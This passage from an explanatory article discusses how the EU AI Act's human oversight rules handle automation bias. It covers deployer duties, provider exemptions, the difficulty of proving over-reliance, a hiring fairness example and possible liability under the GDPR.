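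The Act also divides duties awkwardly. Providers control the screen design and the instructions, but the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, control workload, training and time. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a duty to address it into that article. On that reading, a hospital that gave Nora 30 seconds per scan would find it hard to blame the software's provider alone.

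Some systems may be exempt from these rules. A provider can judge for itself that a system in one of the Act's listed areas poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But automation bias can undermine the grounds for the exemption, because people may defer to a system that its provider intended only as support.

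It would also be difficult to prove that automation bias occurred. A single bad decision rarely shows it, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. But a very short time may be evidence of an impossible workload, as the reports about Lavender show.

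Sometimes it isn't clear whether the recommendation was wrong. Suppose the provider of a hiring system treats a result as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer may still judge the selection fair after looking at the applicants, and EU discrimination law doesn't require him to use the provider's threshold. To decide whether he had relied on the system too much, a court would first have to decide what he should have concluded.

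Article 14 also doesn't settle who must compensate people like April. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive, but AIhub reports that it has been withdrawn. April might have more success under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after the SCHUFA judgment, a company can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still have made an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Herbert's employer could teach him about automation bias and give him full authority to overrule the system, but if he nearly always followed its recommendations, a court might still find that the decision was automated.
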